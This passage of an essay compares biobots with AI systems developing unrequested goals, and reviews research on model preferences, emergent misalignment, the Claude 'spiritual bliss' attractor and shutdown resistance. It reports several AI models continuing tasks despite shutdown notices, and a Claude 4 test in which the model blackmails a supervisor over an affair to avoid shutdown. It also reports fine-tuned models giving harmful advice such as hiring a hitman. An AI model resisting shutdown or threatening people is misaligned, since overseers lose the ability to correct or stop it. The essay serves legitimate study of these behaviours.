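| A side effect of narrow fine-tuning | A model trained to write unsafe code also gives harmful advice | Partly, but fine-tuning changes the weights and nobody edits a biobot's genome |
| A means to many ends | A model avoids shutdown in order to finish a task | No, because the model needs another goal first |
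| Interaction between models | Two copies of a model keep drifting to the same topic | Yes, because unchanged parts are in a new arrangement |

Stand-ins for the intended goal are the oldest worry on the list. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "goal misgeneralization", in which a model pursues something that improved its performance in training but differs from what people wanted. A songbird feeding a cuckoo chick is a closer biological match than a xenobot is. Selection favoured songbirds that fed whatever begged in their nests, because that was usually their own young, so they also feed a cuckoo chick that begs there.

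### Preferences nobody asked for

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's choices fit together. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers for how much a model favours each outcome, that would reproduce its choices. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

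Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the fraction equals 1, and the model should choose the first outcome 84% of the time.

The utilities predicted larger models' choices better. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in under 1%. When the team asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

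Developers probably did not want some of these preferences. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resembled one another, and they suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. If so, these preferences have a history in training, even though nobody specified them.

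A goal should affect what a system does to reach it, so a consistent ranking alone is not a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They confirmed that each model had consistent preferences, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

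| What differed between the two prompts | Which side the percentage refers to | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| A high-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% |
| A plea for effort or no plea | Plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The models wrote better when the prompt pleaded for effort, so the task was not simply too easy. They wrote worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful, so they did respond to some consequences, even though the sponsor was imaginary. But post-training had probably taught them to avoid the harmful causes that Zhou and Ackerman chose, so the one kind of outcome that affected the quality of their work was probably one that developers had trained them to care about.

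Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made choices more consequential by having 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could choose to do a set number of items or twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks requiring the same amount of output. The difference was larger in more capable models.

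The team also let the models write freely, and another model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative". From such essays, the researchers derived 20 questions that would prompt similar writing, and mixed them with 180 real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the 20 "leisure" questions to the others.

Models also avoided questions when the asker would probably not welcome an honest answer. The effect was 310 points on the chess rating scale, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

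Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences "emergent", meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. The label seems right for post-training, since companies want models that will do tedious work. It is less convincing for pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting text by people who find alphabetising dull. The team acknowledges that it had no base models to compare, so it could not tell which preferences came from pretraining. The quality of the writing could also explain the leisure result, since software wrote those 20 questions and the same models preferred well-written questions in general.

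Observing a model's behavior is still a better way to learn its preferences than asking about them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from a model's choices described its later actions much better than its stated preferences did.

### Bad code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a user tired of her husband hire a hitman. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful answers was about 50%. The researchers selected the questions, so these figures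 do not measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

Three controls help to explain the result. The team trained one model on secure code, and another on examples in which the user asked for the same insecure code, for instance to teach a class. It trained a third to comply with harmful requests. None developed the same broad misbehaviour, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the examples showed an assistant harming someone who trusted it.

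A plausible explanation is that a model can most easily produce such examples by imitating a malicious character, and that it then imitates the same character when answering other questions. Betley and colleagues cite researchers who found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened the feature, and questions unrelated to the training then activated it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) add evidence that the original model matters. They recorded a model's internal signals as it read a question before narrow fine-tuning, and used them to partly predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

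This resembles the most ordinary account of biobots, in which a new situation brings out abilities that were already there. The misbehaviour surprised the researchers, but it probably draws on characters the model had learned to imitate from text.

The behaviour is also weak evidence for untrained goals. Betley and colleagues describe it as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". A model can give harmful advice, such as recommending a hitman to one person and an overdose to another, without working towards a goal.

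### Two copies in conversation

The closest match to a xenobot is an experiment that leaves the model itself unchanged. The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes how Anthropic connected two copies and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations contained Sanskrit, emojis, blank space meant as "silence", or talk of cosmic unity. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

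Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reports that it arose without intentional training. An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl, so having one does not imply having a goal.

Some of the evidence looks like persistence. In automated safety tests, about 13% of interactions reached spiritual bliss within 50 turns, even though Claude had a particular task or role. But when Anthropic let copies of Claude end their conversation with each other at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before reaching bliss. They could have kept talking if they had been trying to reach it.

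A small tendency could build up to the same result. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the conversations to repeatedly running a picture through an AI image generator, which can end in a grotesque caricature. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first. A human partner would normally change the subject long before then. Jake Eaton, who interviewed two Anthropic researchers for *Claude Finds God*, also describes the conversations as some sort of feedback loop.

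A second copy may not be necessary. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that single models in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families described subjective experience when prompts kept directing their attention to their own processing. A model's prolonged attention to itself may be the new setting that matters.

The pattern also appears in newer models. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached spiritual or symbolic exchanges in the first half of their dialogues and stayed there. Sonnet 4.5 also sorted the dialogues into phases, so another judge might divide them differently. Conversations between copies of the same model ended similarly, while endings varied between models with some overlap.

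Other Claude models settle on other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later Anthropic tests, lists the most common topic for each model over 200 conversations. It was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), "performativity" for Opus 4.6 (46%), and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%). According to *Section 7*, from the same set of notes, Claude Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty (50%), and 55% of its conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation itself. The set-up was the same each time, so the differences must come from the models, most likely from their training, which can evidently shape such a habit even if nobody intends it to.

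### Avoiding shutdown

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved a list of maths problems. A model had to run a command to receive each new problem. Partway through, it was told that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88–95% of trials.

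This fits the working definition of goal-directedness better than anything in the conversations between copies, because the model found a way around an obstacle. But the researchers had asked it to solve the problems, so its goal probably came from them.

Clearer instructions reduced resistance, which supports this explanation. When a prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3. Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time, but that fell to 2% when the researchers said shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad also describes work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. When the team told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to request problems, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team said it would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system, which should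 have given a model that wanted to survive a reason to resist.

In a more dramatic experiment that Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 was given fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This shows what a model may do in a contrived situation, but the model could have been continuing a familiar plot, since stories about threatened machines are common in human writing.

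There is also a theoretical argument that many goals make survival useful, since a system usually can't finish its work after someone switches it off. Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals at once. Staying on might help it finish a report but conflict with a goal of respecting people's wishes, so we need to know all its goals and how it weighs them. Even if the argument succeeds, it explains only how one goal can lead to another, not where the first goal came from.

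| Behaviour | Did anyone request it? | Did the system overcome obstacles to reach it? | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking outcomes consistently | Not the particular ranking | No sign of extra effort | Preferences in human text |
| Avoiding tedious tasks | Apparently not | Not tested | Human text, or a side effect of post-training |
| Harmful answers after training on bad code | No | Not tested | Imitating a malicious character |
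| Drifting into spiritual talk | Anthropic did not intend it | Sometimes reached despite another task | Small tendencies that build up |
| Avoiding shutdown | People requested the task, not the avoidance | Yes | Finishing the task as instructed |

The table has the same gap as the evidence on biobots. When a system does something it clearly wasn't asked to do, researchers have rarely blocked the behaviour to see whether the system finds another route.

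### How far the comparison goes

The comparison works best when researchers leave the model's weights unchanged. The frog's genome and cells then correspond to the weights and the abilities that training gave the model. Cutting the cap out of the embryo is like moving the model into a setting its training did not cover, and a ball of several thousand cells is like a group of interacting agents. Just as natural selection never compared one xenobot with another, developers may never have scored the model's behaviour in a group.

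Rearranging the same four balls of cells changed how AggreBots moved, and we might likewise learn little about a thousand AI agents by testing one. Groups of agents therefore deserve particular attention in testing, although the AggreBot result doesn't predict what they will do.

Several differences weaken the comparison:

- In training, software works out how a small change to each weight would affect the model's score, then adjusts the whole network. Developers can apply this to any behaviour they notice. If they disliked the spiritual conversations, they could train copies of the model on better ones. Nobody has bred xenobots to change what they do.
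- Language models learn from text in which people want, plan and scheme. That gives them a ready supply of goals to imitate, which frog skin lacks. Unrequested goals may therefore be more likely in AI than in biobots, but for a reason that biobots can't illustrate.
- A xenobot's cells have to keep burning yolk and repairing themselves, or they die. The weights of a language model stay the same in a file whether or not anyone runs it. If a model acts to preserve itself, that tendency must come from somewhere other than the upkeep of a body.
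- Models respond to explanations. One added instruction eliminated shutdown resistance in GPT-5, whereas researchers can't explain to a xenobot what they would like it to do.

These differences have opposing effects. Training on human text makes unrequested goals in AI more likely, while the ability to retrain makes them easier to remove once someone finds them. Adjusting the whole network can also cause the kind of spillover that Betley and colleagues saw. So we can't estimate how often a behaviour will occur in AI by slightly adjusting its frequency in biobots.

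### From biobots to AI, step by step

An argument from biobots to unrequested goals in AI might go like this:

1. Biobots have goals.
2. Natural selection did not give them those goals.
3. Therefore, a system can have goals that did not come from the process that shaped its parts.
4. Training shapes an AI system much as natural selection shapes cells.
5. Therefore, we should expect AI systems to have goals that their training did not give them.

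Premise 1 is the weakest, because no experiment has shown a biobot steering towards an end state. Levin's descriptions can make the evidence sound stronger than it is. In a talk to roboticists, *Intrinsic motivation in evolved, engineered, and hybrid systems*, he says that anthrobots drive along a scratch in a layer of neurons, pick a spot and start to repair the gap, and he calls this an intrinsic motivation. In the published experiment, researchers placed the clumps of anthrobots across the scratch by hand.

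Premise 2 may also fail, because very general evolved abilities could explain what biobots do. Similarly, an AI model trained on millions of varied tasks may have learned general habits, so a habit that appears in a new setting may still be a product of training.

Premise 4 is partly true. Training and natural selection both keep what works, but training acts directly on the AI system that people use, whereas selection never acted on biobots.

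Even if all the premises were true, one example of an unselected goal would show only that such goals are possible, not that we should expect them in a different kind of system. For that, we would need to know how often they arise. Thorstad finds a similar gap in the argument about shutdown, where evidence that some models resist shutdown in some situations does not show that they would resist it in a catastrophe.

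The argument is much stronger if it is about behaviours rather than goals, since selection never favoured swimming as a ball of skin. The conclusion would then be that an AI system in a new setting may do things that its training never specifically rewarded. The conversations between copies of Claude already show this directly, so biobots illustrate the point but add no new evidence.

### What Levin thinks about AI

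In an interview with Thought Economics, Levin makes a broader claim than the argument above. He says people normally obtain a capable system by writing its code, evolving it or training it, but biobots got their abilities in none of these ways. He thinks these abilities have another source, which also contributes to AI systems. In his view, people build bodies and machines in which something else also happens, rather than making minds.

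His evidence from computing is the rows of self-sorting numbers, which he says have "side-quests" that no one asked for. He argues that if a few lines of code can do this, we should be humble about a model with a trillion parameters. We have good reasons for that humility, but the sorting rows are a weak one, because their rules seem enough to explain their behavior.

Levin suggests that a language model's words may have little to do with any mind it has. Developers force it to talk, so he thinks the interesting behaviour would be whatever it does that they neither required nor forbade. He says he does not know how closely its words are connected to its mind, if at all.

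If Levin is right, most of the experiments above measure the wrong thing. We would learn little about what a model seeks from its talk of bliss, or from its denial that it has a mind, which Levin points out developers train it to give. This caution is useful, but it makes his larger claim hard to test, because it is unclear what a hidden mind would do that researchers could observe. He would need to name in advance a behaviour that neither the training nor the mechanics of the network would lead us to expect.

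Levin does not think AI is the most important case. In his talk to roboticists, he says that new kinds of living and part-living beings will raise harder questions than language models do. In *Artificial Intelligences* (2025), he argues that debates about AI neglect developmental biology and are really about questions that living things face too. In *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, he objects to the sharp line people draw between living things and "mere machines".

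In another part of the essay, quoted in MindBlog's *The Fear of Diverse Intelligences Like AI* (2024), Levin asks why evolution should have "an eternal monopoly" on producing systems with goals. The blog is sympathetic, but it adds that language models are not intelligent in Levin's broader sense. A homing torpedo shows that evolution has no monopoly on behavioural goals, but its designers gave it its goal, so it isn't evidence that goals can arise without design, training or selection.

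### Testing in new settings

A training objective does not specify everything an AI system will do. This is true whatever biologists conclude about xenobots, so developers have to test models in settings that differ from training.

A test has to include obstacles to distinguish goals from odd habits. Suppose a model prefers writing metaphors to sorting words. Researchers could remove the metaphor task from the list of options and put it in a folder that the model has to search for. They would also hide a task to which the model is indifferent, to measure how often it searches anyway. If the model searched longer and tried more routes to find the metaphor task, its preference would be much more like a goal.

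The conversations between copies need a similar test. Researchers could interrupt one halfway through and ask the copies to plan a bus timetable. Each copy reads the earlier conversation before it replies, so the old text might lead it back to spiritual topics. Researchers should therefore delete that text in half the runs. If the copies in those runs returned to bliss no faster than a fresh pair that began with the timetable, the old text would be enough to explain any faster return in the other runs.

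AI is much easier to test in this way than biobots are, because researchers can start thousands of identical copies from the same point, whereas no two xenobots are identical. But tests can still miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour never appears in 200 conversations, its true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. One that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would probably not appear in the test, but would occur about 100 times in a million.

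New tests can also change a developer's overall judgement. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations.
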